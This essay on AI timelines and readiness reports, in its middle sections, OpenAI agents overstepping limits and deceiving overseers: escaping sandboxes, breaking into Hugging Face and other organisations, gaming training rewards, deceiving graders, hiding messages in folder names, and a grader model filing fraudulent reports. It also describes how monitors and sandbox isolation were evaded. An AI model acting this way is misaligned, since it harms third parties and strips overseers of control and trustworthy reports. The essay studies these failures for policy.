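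### Staff and money

The US government's AI testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. IFP recommends that Congress give it 184 staff and $84 million a year. IFP calls this a minimum and expects that managing a response to automated AI research would take far more. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, suggested $50 to $100 million.

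These are small sums by the standards of AI companies. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a 250-day working year. At that rate, 140 researchers would use up CAISI's whole recommended budget. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day, and 15 researchers at that rate would use up the budget. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but a public agency might have to pay something close to them.

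IFP considers CAISI's independence more important than its size. It wants CAISI to report directly to a senior official, place staff inside the companies and organize outside evaluators. Congress could make these changes in a single law. Hiring takes longer, especially when AI companies want the same people, so it would be easier if advanced AI arrived later.

### Whether governments used the time they had

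More time helps only if people use it. A distant danger is easy to neglect, and lobbyists have years to weaken or repeal any laws passed to address it. A danger that seems close can push governments to act. If urgency matters more than time, short timelines could leave governments better prepared and make them less likely to fall behind.

Government action from 2023 to 2026 offers a rough test of whether policy can keep up with AI progress. In the autumn of 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results, and the UK and the US each announced an AI safety institute. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and his administration later removed "safety" from the US institute's name. California's governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, in 2025. The EU passed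 its AI Act in 2024, then in 2026 postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months.

This is a poor record, but years of work did lead to three useful results. If AGI had arrived in 2024, the EU would have had no power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, California would have had no frontier AI law, and METR would not yet have published its first time horizons.

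Governments and AI companies became more active in 2026 as timelines shortened. The two federal bills on incidents appeared in June and July, around the time of the open letter from company employees. In September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI, and the heads of six technology companies promised internal controls and outside auditors in an accord signed with the White House. OpenAI now wants the law to require companies to report signs that AI is accelerating its own development. Urgency probably explains some of this activity, but the Hugging Face attack makes it hard to say how much came from forecasts.

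Almost all of the quick responses are voluntary. Nobody can enforce the White House accord in court, and a dialogue with China is not a treaty. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* describes another quick response. After recent advances in cryptography, US security agencies and eight large companies urged a rapid move to encryption that quantum computers can't break. Replacing the existing encryption will take far longer than writing the statements did.

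Politicians also don't reliably share experts' alarm. When Trump revoked Biden's order, the leaders of AI companies were already predicting AGI within a few years. Forecasts alone may create little urgency in government, and by the time an accident creates more, there may be little time left to act.

Urgency can also produce bad laws. IFP worries that if governments have no plan when the public becomes alarmed, they will adopt crude measures such as a ban on new data centers. One of the AI Futures Project's commenters thought supporters should draft a bill now, so it is ready when the next accident makes Congress willing to pass it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an accounting reform, became law about eight months after Enron went bankrupt.

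On that view, a fast response depends on preparation that takes a long time. If timelines are short, governments would have plenty of urgency but few finished bills and few trained staff to carry them out. With more time, they could write the bills and train the staff, provided that somebody keeps paying for this work while the danger still seems remote.

### Measuring readiness

A simple measure of whether evaluators are keeping up would be the share of time in which they have a working test for the strongest models. METR published its first time horizons in March 2025, and its measurements of the strongest models were more or less reliable until May 2026. From then until November, it had no reliable measurement of them. By this rough count, the test worked for 14 of about 20 months.

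One gap in evaluation coverage isn't enough to tell whether evaluators fell behind because AI came too early or because it advanced too fast. If coverage kept falling whenever AI advanced faster, however many staff evaluators had, they would be no more able to keep up with a fast takeoff in 2045 than in 2028. If coverage improved as evaluators gained staff, money and access, an early arrival would be worse because they would have had less time to build up those resources. By early September, METR had published no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. It says limited capacity is one reason it skips some models, which suggests that more staff would have helped.

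The dates on which laws take effect are a weak guide to whether governments can keep up, since a law can be in force and still not cover the problem. A drill would be more informative. IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines for very rapid AI progress, mainly because officials and companies would have to plan together for the day after it begins. They could also rehearse their response, starting with an evaluator's warning about an unreleased model and counting the days until a company receives an order it has to obey. If that takes more than 75 days, then at OpenAI's recent pace the order would concern a model the company has already replaced.

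## Do people have time to learn from early AI harms?

When alignment work fails and evaluators miss the failure, learning from the damage can still help if people fix the cause before a stronger system arrives. In the UK, for example, collisions between cars and pedestrians rose and later fell, partly because of speed limits and road safety campaigns. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that society will have to adapt to AI in the same way. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm that an AI capability does without changing which capabilities exist or who has them.

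### From a harm to a lesson

Bernardi and colleagues describe harm from AI as a series of steps. A company develops a capability, the capability spreads, a person uses it harmfully or an AI system acts harmfully by itself, this causes an initial harm, and larger damage follows. People can adapt at the last three steps. Avoidance makes the harmful act harder or more costly, defense keeps it from causing the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows.

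The attack on Hugging Face illustrates the difference between avoidance, defense and remedy. On July 10, one of OpenAI's agents found 14 working Hugging Face passwords, or "tokens", in a public dataset. Avoidance would have meant removing them earlier. Defense would have meant isolating the servers that process users' files, so that a malicious file couldn't expose the company's own credentials. Hugging Face did replace the stolen credentials, which was a remedy. None of these measures required Hugging Face to know how OpenAI trains its models.

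Adaptation is a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, put it in place and measure whether it works. Bernardi and colleagues call the ability to keep doing this "resilience". When the cycle starts with an actual harm, it has roughly six steps: the harm occurs, somebody detects it, investigators attribute it to a system and a cause, they disclose it to people who can act, somebody develops a fix, and the fix spreads to everyone exposed.

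These steps mostly happen in order, so their delays add up. If the whole sequence takes 120 days, a company that replaces its strongest model every 75 days will have released one newer model by the time the fix has spread, and a company that does so every 30 days will have released four.

Bernardi and colleagues warned that AI might create problems faster than society could put solutions in place. They thought this would be especially dangerous for harms that become permanent unless stopped early. Their example was AI disrupting the labor market so badly that society becomes unstable, which would be harder to deal with than the first wave of automation.

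### Two months of missed signs

The Hugging Face attack is the best-documented test of these steps, and its first signs appeared two months earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, on May 12 an agent asked other agents for a missing file by leaving a note on Artifactory, a service that supplied agents with software packages. Other agents found such notes and turned them into a message board. By May 26, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed both the message board and some forbidden internet access.

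On June 27, a security tool flagged agents probing the network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit security flaws, and advised that there was no need to stop it. California's attorney general says the staff thought it was part of the test, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026).

The agents then overloaded Artifactory, which went down on July 4. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control, so they rebuilt the service, closed the security holes they had found and restarted the cybersecurity tests on July 7. Agents reached the public internet again 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

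That first repair failed partly because it changed the servers but not the agents. OpenAI had trained some of the agents while the message board and internet access existed. When the agents could no longer leave notes in files, they wrote messages in folder names. The leaders of the response had not yet understood that the message board mattered.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since the break-in began |
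|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face's servers | July 11 | 0 |
| Hugging Face discloses the breach | July 16 | 5 |
| An alert leads OpenAI to investigate its agents | July 19 | 8 |
| OpenAI links its agents to the breach | July 20 | 9 |
| OpenAI discloses its role | July 21 | 10 |
| OpenAI stops running and training the main model involved | July 25 | 14 |
| OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | August 18 | 38 |
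| OpenAI and outside investigators publish reports | August 26 | 46 |
| California sues OpenAI | November 16 | 128 |

Nine days is fast for attributing a cyberattack, but OpenAI was lucky. A separate group of agents set off the July 19 alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI learned of the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, citing the company's presentation at a security conference). If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone, the company might have taken much longer to realize that it was the attacker. Attribution took 69 days when measured from the first note on the message board.

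Late detection also gives a flaw time to get worse, because agents may be learning to repeat it. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which made the same trick more likely next time. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more common during the training that contributed to the attack.

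OpenAI now has AI monitors that read its agents' written reasoning, and it wants them to notify staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate in hindsight, and the models' reasoning is becoming less revealing, but detecting harm is the step that AI can most easily speed up.

Finding the cause takes longer. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who worked for METR and Redwood Research (a nonprofit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI), had six days at OpenAI's offices. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at July 7 to 13. The behavior had emerged in May, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of how the behavior began.

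METR has since called for independent investigations that trace misbehavior to particular training runs and check whether the planned fixes address the cause. According to The Decoder, METR admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months, which may be long enough for OpenAI to replace the model.

### Harms that took months to find

Hugging Face noticed the attack on it and said so. Less noticeable incidents took much longer to become known. The table gives the number of days from each incident to the next steps, with ranges where only the month is known.

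| Incident | Developer noticed | Developer told the victim or the public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face (July 11) | 8 | 9 |
| OpenAI agent escapes during training (September 20) | Same day | 5 |
| OpenAI agent opens Australian Medicare files (June 18) | 44 to 74 | 84 |
| OpenAI agent spends money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet (June 26) | 67 to 96 | About 110 |
| Anthropic models break into outside organizations (from April) | Unknown | 91 to 120 for the earliest |

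All three of the slow cases took longer than the 75 days between OpenAI's last two flagship releases. The cryptocurrency incident involved a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family. OpenAI discovered the incident in September, the month it released Sol's successor, so it had almost certainly finished training the successor by then.

If the length of task that models can do doubles every four months, it grows by about 30 percent in the 46 days between the Hugging Face break-in and the published reports, and by about 90 percent in the 110 days OpenAI took to disclose the cryptocurrency incident. If it doubles every two months, it grows by about 70 percent and 255 percent over the same periods. People learning from an incident that old are studying a much weaker system than the one already in use.

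Some of the delay occurred because OpenAI did not begin reviewing its records for misbehavior until July. It discovered many old incidents only after that. It should find new incidents faster now that it monitors its training runs.

But the backlog makes it hard to tell whether the problem is getting better. By mid-October, OpenAI had described 19 incidents on its disclosure page, most of them from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The apparent sharp drop over the summer may not be real, because if an incident takes up to three months to find, an October count would miss much of what happened after July.

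Companies can also know about a harm and say little. OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had hijacked a German wiki until Reuters reported it. According to Fortune, unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face case as a security incident, for which it had an established procedure. It had treated the wiki case as an instance of misalignment like others it had already described. It conceded that its disclosure practices needed to expand.

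*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published six more incidents under a new disclosure framework by September 17. That was quick, but in its November lawsuit California claimed that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Infobae reports that OpenAI had made 27 of these public, or about a third. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI company has found.

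Outsiders can't learn from the other two thirds. A rival can't check its own test environments for a flaw it has never heard of, and an organization won't know to change its passwords if it hasn't learned that agents entered its systems. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, which helps those organizations but not the rest of the industry.

### Whether the lessons held

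In its August report, OpenAI promised several independent layers of isolation, so that one failure wouldn't let an agent out. Twenty-five days later, on September 20, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models on September 25, hours after it disclosed that its agents had also behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes this as the company's second halt in three months.

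OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of its systems. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate that the isolation should have blocked. The agents had shown the same abilities in July. OpenAI said none of them had found an easy route to the internet that its monitors would have missed. It fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on October 1.

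OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, apparently counting from the escape, while California counts five days from the announcement. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether even 11 days was enough. On October 22, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified this when The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared.

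OpenAI therefore seems to have improved more quickly at detecting escapes than at preventing them. Its agents used the message board for weeks before the company understood what was happening, whereas it dealt with the September escape immediately. That improvement matters a lot while an escaped agent can do only limited damage in a few hours, but it would matter much less if an agent could do something irreversible in that time.

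On October 6, five days after training resumed, OpenAI caught a different failure, in which a model it uses to grade other models tried to upload fraudulent reports about its findings. OpenAI increasingly relies on models to watch other models, so this failure affects the detection step that had just improved.

Fixes can also take a long time to spread, since an AI company can repair its own servers in days but can't make everyone else update theirs. During the September tests, OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web's software depends on. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they didn't release a new version then. Ordinary users were still exposed about eight months after the correction.

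### The case that early harms teach enough

The world reacted quickly to the incidents of 2026 compared with its response to earlier technologies. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. Within 76 days of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had announced two pauses in training. It later shelved a model, partly because the model did not stay within its authority, and bills on incident reporting were already before Congress. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. By November, California was asking a court to make the company change how it tests models.

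The attack also did little damage for a warning of this size. California says it occupied Hugging Face's security team for two weeks. If future warnings do as little damage and people respond as fast, there could still be time for several rounds of correction even if powerful AI arrives early.

Most of the changes so far were voluntary, though, like the White House accord, and companies can undo them. President Trump responded to the September incidents by saying the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. In a race, people can understand a warning and still decide that slowing down would be worse than continuing.

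### Explaining a warning away

People also disagree about what a warning means. OpenAI called the July attack a "warning shot", according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but OpenAI's technical report described the attack as an outlier caused by "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. In preliminary experiments, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test when they ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI gives its customers.

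California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state blames OpenAI for testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The June alert and OpenAI's decision to restart the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service both support this view.

Both accounts are partly right, since impossible tasks made cheating more tempting and weak oversight let it continue. OpenAI's explanation suggests removing impossible tasks and using the customer safeguards in tests. But California's explanation gives reason to doubt that a company under pressure to release models will keep those safeguards on. A court may take years to decide which explanation it accepts, and OpenAI is training new models in the meantime.

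People can stop reacting to warnings that come often. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agents both exceeded their instructions and used some form of deception. METR began the list for a report covering February and March, well before the July attack. Many small incidents should be ideal for learning, because investigators can look for patterns in them. But Mowshowitz complained in July on his blog, thezvi, that "we have become numb to all this" and now respond to misaligned models only when they cause practical problems for a planned release.

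### Failures that give no rehearsal

In an essay for Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, called it a major warning shot that might be the last one. The agents were unusually easy to learn from because they wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the automated graders and left their messages on a board that investigators could read. The kind of AI that Bostrom warned about, which behaves well until it is strong enough to misbehave, would leave much less evidence and might fail visibly only once.

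Other dangers may never produce a dramatic incident. Bernardi and colleagues describe companies, governments and armies gradually handing more decisions to AI because it seems cheaper or better. Each handover could look sensible, while people slowly lose the ability to overrule the whole system. There would be no breach to detect and no obvious day to announce a pause. More time might make this harm worse, since institutions would have longer to become dependent on AI.

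More time before AGI also produces few warnings if AI stays weak. The Hugging Face attack required agents that could find unknown software flaws, work for days and coordinate with hundreds of others, which the chatbots of 2023 couldn't do. So it matters here too why AGI arrives late. If researchers were stuck until shortly before AGI, people would have little experience with dangerous systems. If governments instead held AI at roughly its present level for ten years, people could learn from many alarming failures by systems that can't yet take over.

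People can adapt to some AI dangers before they cause visible failures. Before AI tools for finding security flaws became widespread, two US government research agencies invested in protecting infrastructure against them. Companies can also release a model in stages, which gives people time to adjust before everyone has it. Extra years would help with both, but this preparation depends on anticipating the right danger.

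The length of the takeoff limits how often people can learn from mistakes. If it takes four months to get from a harm to a widely adopted fix, a twelve-month takeoff allows at most three rounds of learning and a six-month takeoff allows one. Faster detection would save only part of that time, because investigations, negotiations and software updates would still run at human speed. OpenAI's first repair in July lasted less than two days, but with only one round, people would have to diagnose the first serious failure correctly and fix it everywhere on the first attempt.

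## Does waiting add dangers through spare compute and wider access?

A later AGI would give people longer to check AI systems, pass laws and learn from accidents. It would also give factories longer to make chips, and more companies and governments time to learn how to build strong models. Spare chips could make the takeoff more sudden, leaving fewer chances to correct mistakes, and each additional builder might release a misaligned system. If these effects are large, short timelines make some premises of the catastrophe argument less likely and others more likely.

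### Hardware, algorithms and money

An overhang is progress that somebody could make quickly but hasn't made yet. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, defines it as the extent to which leading companies could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and were allowed to, especially by training with more computing power. That progress can come from three sources:

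- hardware, meaning more and better chips than anyone has yet used for training;
- algorithms, meaning more efficient methods that researchers haven't yet found or applied;
- willingness to spend, meaning chips that already exist but that no leading company has yet paid to use.

Altman's 2023 claim that an early AGI leaves less of a compute overhang confused some readers because they had different sources of overhang in mind. One objection was that companies are still far from the largest training runs they could afford, so an AGI that came soon would leave a great deal of computing power unused. On another reading, he meant the gap between the computing power the first AGI needs and the smaller amount an efficient design would need. AI researchers could close that gap quickly during a takeoff, and the gap would supposedly be wider if AGI came later.

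The efficiency gap is the algorithmic progress that nobody has made yet, so its size depends on why AGI came early. Suppose AGI needs 1,000 units of computing power with today's algorithms and 1 unit with the best possible ones. A company that reaches AGI now by spending heavily uses 1,000 units and leaves a thousandfold improvement to find. If researchers first make algorithms ten times as efficient, the company needs 100 units and leaves a hundredfold improvement. Early AGI therefore leaves a larger gap if it came from heavy spending than if it came from fast algorithmic progress.

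Altman was right about hardware, since an early AGI would arrive when chips are fewer and weaker, but his critics were right about spending. Neither side's claim about algorithms can be judged without knowing what made AGI early.

### What a pause leaves behind

If computing power doubles every six months, companies will have four times as much at the end of a one-year pause in training as at the start. In general, available computing power grows by a factor of 2^(*p*/*d*) during a pause of *p* months, where *d* is the doubling time in months.

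The right doubling time depends on what one measures. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But part of that growth came from companies using a larger share of the world's chips, and only the chips themselves would accumulate during a pause. According to Epoch AI, the chip capacity added each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly six times in 2023.

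| Epoch AI's measure | Left by a one-year pause | Left by a three-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| New AI computing capacity per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 16× |
| World stock of AI computing power, 2025 | 3× | 27× |
| Largest single data center, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 35× |
| Frontier training runs, since 2020 | 5× | 125× |

Better algorithms would add to this if research on them continued. If the computing needed for a given result fell by two-thirds in a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cited, and the chip stock tripled, the chips available after a year's pause would be equivalent to about nine times the original computing power.

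The danger from the leftover compute depends on the rules after the pause. The table uses the earlier simple case, in which computing power doubles every six months and training stops for a year.

| Limit on training compute after the pause | What happens |
|---|---|
| None | Companies can use four times as much at once, so a year's growth arrives in one step |
| May double every three months | Training compute grows at twice the old pace and rejoins the old trend after a year |
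| May double every six months | The old pace resumes, AI stays a year behind the old trend, and the fourfold surplus is never used |

With no limit, the pause replaces a year of gradual progress with a year of studying one generation of models. As with any extra time, that helps most if the paused models are close to the dangerous kind. The strictest rule avoids the jump, but regulators then have to restrain companies that could do four times as much at any time by breaking it.

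The surplus grows quickly if governments hold training at a fixed level. If computing power grew 2.5 times a year, there would be nearly 10,000 times as much after ten years. This is one reason the AI Futures Project's Plan A controls the supply of new chips as well as training.

### How much compute is spare today

Leading AI companies can still grow without waiting for new chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Smaller AI companies and other software, such as social media recommendation systems, used much of the rest. A company with enough money could outbid these users for their chips. OpenAI could have expanded its computing power seven- to tenfold by taking every chip in the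 world.

That room may not last. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's has been tripling. Epoch illustrates the limit by supposing that OpenAI and Anthropic together have a fifth of the total and that both growth rates continue. The two companies' share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. After that, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its spending every year, starting near $1 trillion. Epoch doubts that this is possible unless AI dramatically accelerates economic growth.

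If AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028, a front-runner could therefore still expand suddenly by buying up other people's chips, which might no longer be possible by the early 2030s. This contradicts the simple version of Altman's argument. The estimates are tentative because most companies don't publish their computing power. Annual figures for the leading companies' share would show whether the spending overhang is disappearing.

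Chips are also getting better at running AI agents, the job that matters most in a takeoff. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6 times. Even if the number of chips grew no faster, a company would have more automated researchers for each year it waited to automate AI research.

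### Cars, warships and optical cables

For AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger searched several hundred graphs for a technology that jumped suddenly after a pause, and found no good example. He looked for a steady trend, a pause caused by something outside the technology, and then a burst of growth that returned it to the trend.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when factories turned to war production, but engineers kept improving aircraft engines. The record made no further significant gains until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke it. Speeds then rose very rapidly for two years before stalling again slightly below the old trend.

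Heninger offered several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. For example, biologists suspended recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and strict guidelines later replaced the suspension. Investors and talented people also leave restricted fields, and the people take longer to return. Finally, a ban reduces demand for the technology's inputs, which can slow their improvement. Jet engines kept improving without record-breaking cars, which accounted for almost none of the demand for them, but AI companies buy a large share of the world's advanced chips.

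The essay *Against “argument from overhang risk”* adds that some steps have to happen in sequence. For instance, a company can't build the tools for very large training runs until it has learned from somewhat smaller ones. Using parts of the overhang could therefore take nearly as long after a pause as it would have without one.

The argument about chip demand was stronger when Heninger made it, around the end of 2023. Companies now earn large sums by running models for customers. Epoch notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A limit on training would leave most of that business intact, as long as customers still wanted the existing models. OpenAI's August restrictions on its strongest models also left little computing power idle. A ban on all AI research would probably reduce chip investment much more than a ban on the largest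 training runs, so it might leave a smaller overhang.

A reader on AI Impacts' blog gave another reason to doubt the historical comparison. Most technologies advance through research on the technology itself, so pausing that research stops progress and nothing accumulates. AI may depend more on computing power, which will keep getting cheaper during a pause.

In the forum discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, another reader suggested the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as an example. The treaties restricted warships while aircraft kept improving, and the United States then built carriers very quickly during the Second World War. Heninger found a possible overhang for the US navy, perhaps one for Italy's, and none for the other great powers. He concluded that the tonnage data were too unreliable to use, and that navies grow mainly because of the international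 situation. The United States would have built many carriers for a war with Japan even without the treaties.

Two cases fit the pattern better, but Heninger set them aside because technical difficulty had caused their pauses. One generation of optical cable came late because it needed three design changes at once, and capacity then shot back up to the trend. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, each driven by a new design. These cases are little evidence about the effects of a ban, but they are the better precedents for an AGI that comes late because it is hard to build. Two cases among hundreds of graphs are weak evidence, but they suggest that a hard problem can produce late and abrupt progress without government involvement.

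The best direct evidence would come from a company that stopped making larger training runs for a year or more and then resumed. The overhang would be real if its models caught up to the old trend, but not if they only resumed the old rate of improvement. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted weeks at most, which is too short to tell.

### Why hurrying can backfire too

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* represents the three overhangs mathematically. In the model, capability is the sum of the logarithms of spending, hardware efficiency and algorithmic efficiency. Takeoff begins when capability reaches a fixed threshold, so a company that gets there with less of one input must have used more of another. The peak speed of the takeoff depends on how much room remains in each input and how quickly companies can use it up. Algorithms matter most because they have the most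 room left and improving them doesn't require building factories.

In this model, spending more before takeoff leaves more algorithmic progress for later, as in the example of the 1,000 units. It also gives the company a larger computer, which can run more copies of the new AI as researchers. A hundredfold increase in spending allows about ten times as many copies, which together do about three times as much research.

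In the model, tripling the rate at which companies use up their room to spend before takeoff raised the peak speed from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year, or from a tenfold improvement every two weeks to one every week. Without the extra AI researchers, the peak speed rose only from 25.5 to 28. Almost all of the increase therefore depends on those researchers, and the model's author concedes that their effect could be "largely overestimated". The author also chose many of the parameters somewhat arbitrarily and warned that the model, which took 33 hours of work, may be wrong in important ways.

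The same reasoning is an argument against pausing algorithmic research. If chips improve while researchers stop looking for better methods, the first AGI will use a larger computer, and more improvements will remain for AI to find. In this model, efficiency research slows takeoff, so pausing it makes takeoff faster, as does rushing toward AGI by spending. But more efficient algorithms also bring AGI closer and put it within reach of more people, and the model leaves out both drawbacks.

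A commenter objected that the model treats room to spend as fixed, when it actually grows as factories make more chips. Spending quickly today therefore leaves less room later than there would otherwise be. How much this helps depends on whether chip production responds to the spending. If every extra order leads to another factory, the new chips replace the room that was used up.

Tom Davidson built a more detailed model at Open Philanthropy and described it in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He measured takeoff from AI that could readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. His model can support either side of the debate, depending on what makes AGI late:

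- If AGI is easier to build, it comes earlier and takeoff is faster, because there is less distance between partial and full automation. Cutting the assumed training requirement by a factor of 100,000 raised his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year from about 25 to about 40 percent.
- If the difficulty of AGI is fixed, an earlier AGI goes with a slower takeoff, because AI that speeds up research must have come sooner. In his model, making takeoff two years shorter delays AGI by three years.

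Davidson also estimated that if nobody could train AGI by about 2035, the world would have enough computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI then available. Companies might use that power to get better results from those systems, for example by having them try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. This could bring full automation of AI research forward by several years. A large hardware overhang might therefore limit how late AGI can arrive.

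### More people who could build it

Waiting also lets a given capability spread. This is easiest to see with open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run and modify them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Its earlier estimate was three months, so the overall gap has not been closing.

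The gap in hacking ability is similar or somewhat longer, and may be shrinking. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten months. These estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models* compared public and private benchmarks and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though some private tests may have used degraded copies of the open models.

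Using a capability also gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. Even at the slowest rate, a hacking campaign that needs $1 million worth of AI today would need about $12,000 worth two years later.

Training costs fall more slowly but matter more for who can build their own dangerous system. Suppose, hypothetically, that the first dangerous model costs $10 billion to train. Chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, by Epoch's estimate, and algorithms may cut the required computing by two-thirds.

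| Years after the first dangerous model becomes possible | Cost if only chips improve | Cost if algorithms improve too |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| 1 | $7.7 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 3 | $4.6 billion | $170 million |
| 5 | $2.7 billion | $11 million |

If a pause stopped only the largest training runs, after five years thousands of firms might be able to afford a project that only a few giant companies could afford at the start. A pause that also stopped algorithmic research would keep the project expensive, but it would be much harder for governments to enforce.

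These costs start to fall when a dangerous model first becomes possible, so the effect of a delay depends on its cause. If governments ban a system that companies could build in 2028, it gets cheaper to build every year the ban lasts. If AGI arrives in 2035 because it needs an enormous amount of computing power, its cost will not have had time to fall, and only the richest builders will be able to afford it at first. If it arrives in 2035 because researchers were missing an idea, it may be cheap from the start, since suitable chips will be widespread and a single publication can spread the idea.

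Better evidence on training costs would narrow this uncertainty. Researchers could record how much a follower spends to match each frontier model one, two and three years after its release. They would have to count followers who trained from scratch separately from those who copied a stronger model's outputs, because copying only works when a stronger model exists.

### The lead over China

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. That roughly matches the open-weight lag of four months, or nearly twice that on private tests. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI ranks first among open models for hacking ability.

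The lead in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in November that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. China also gets chips that are hard to count. It recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

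The compute gap between the United States and China may shrink if AGI comes late. Forethought expects that China is more likely to make its own advanced chips on longer timelines. It also says that later takeoffs are more likely to depend on producing chips quickly, and that China may be better than the United States at expanding industrial production. A US company in 2040 might therefore have a shorter lead, and so less time for safety work, than one in 2028.

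That would matter less if both countries had agreed to limit AI, and an agreement might be easier once neither side had much of an advantage to give up. Without one, a deliberate American delay would shrink the lead, while a delay caused by technical difficulty would slow both countries. Whether the lead is likely to last can be judged from how much computing power each country adds in a year, including smuggled chips. Comparing models alone can mislead, because a country with few chips can stay close behind by learning from the leader's models and still lack the capacity to run a takeoff of its own.

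### What defenders do with the time

The delay before a capability spreads gives people time to prepare. AISI describes it as a window in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. AISI also warns that releasing a dangerous open-weight model cannot be undone, because nobody can recall the copies.

The window is short compared with how long fixes can take to spread, as the Brotli flaw showed. Attackers can also use a published fix to build an attack. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 did this with security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. It produced working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

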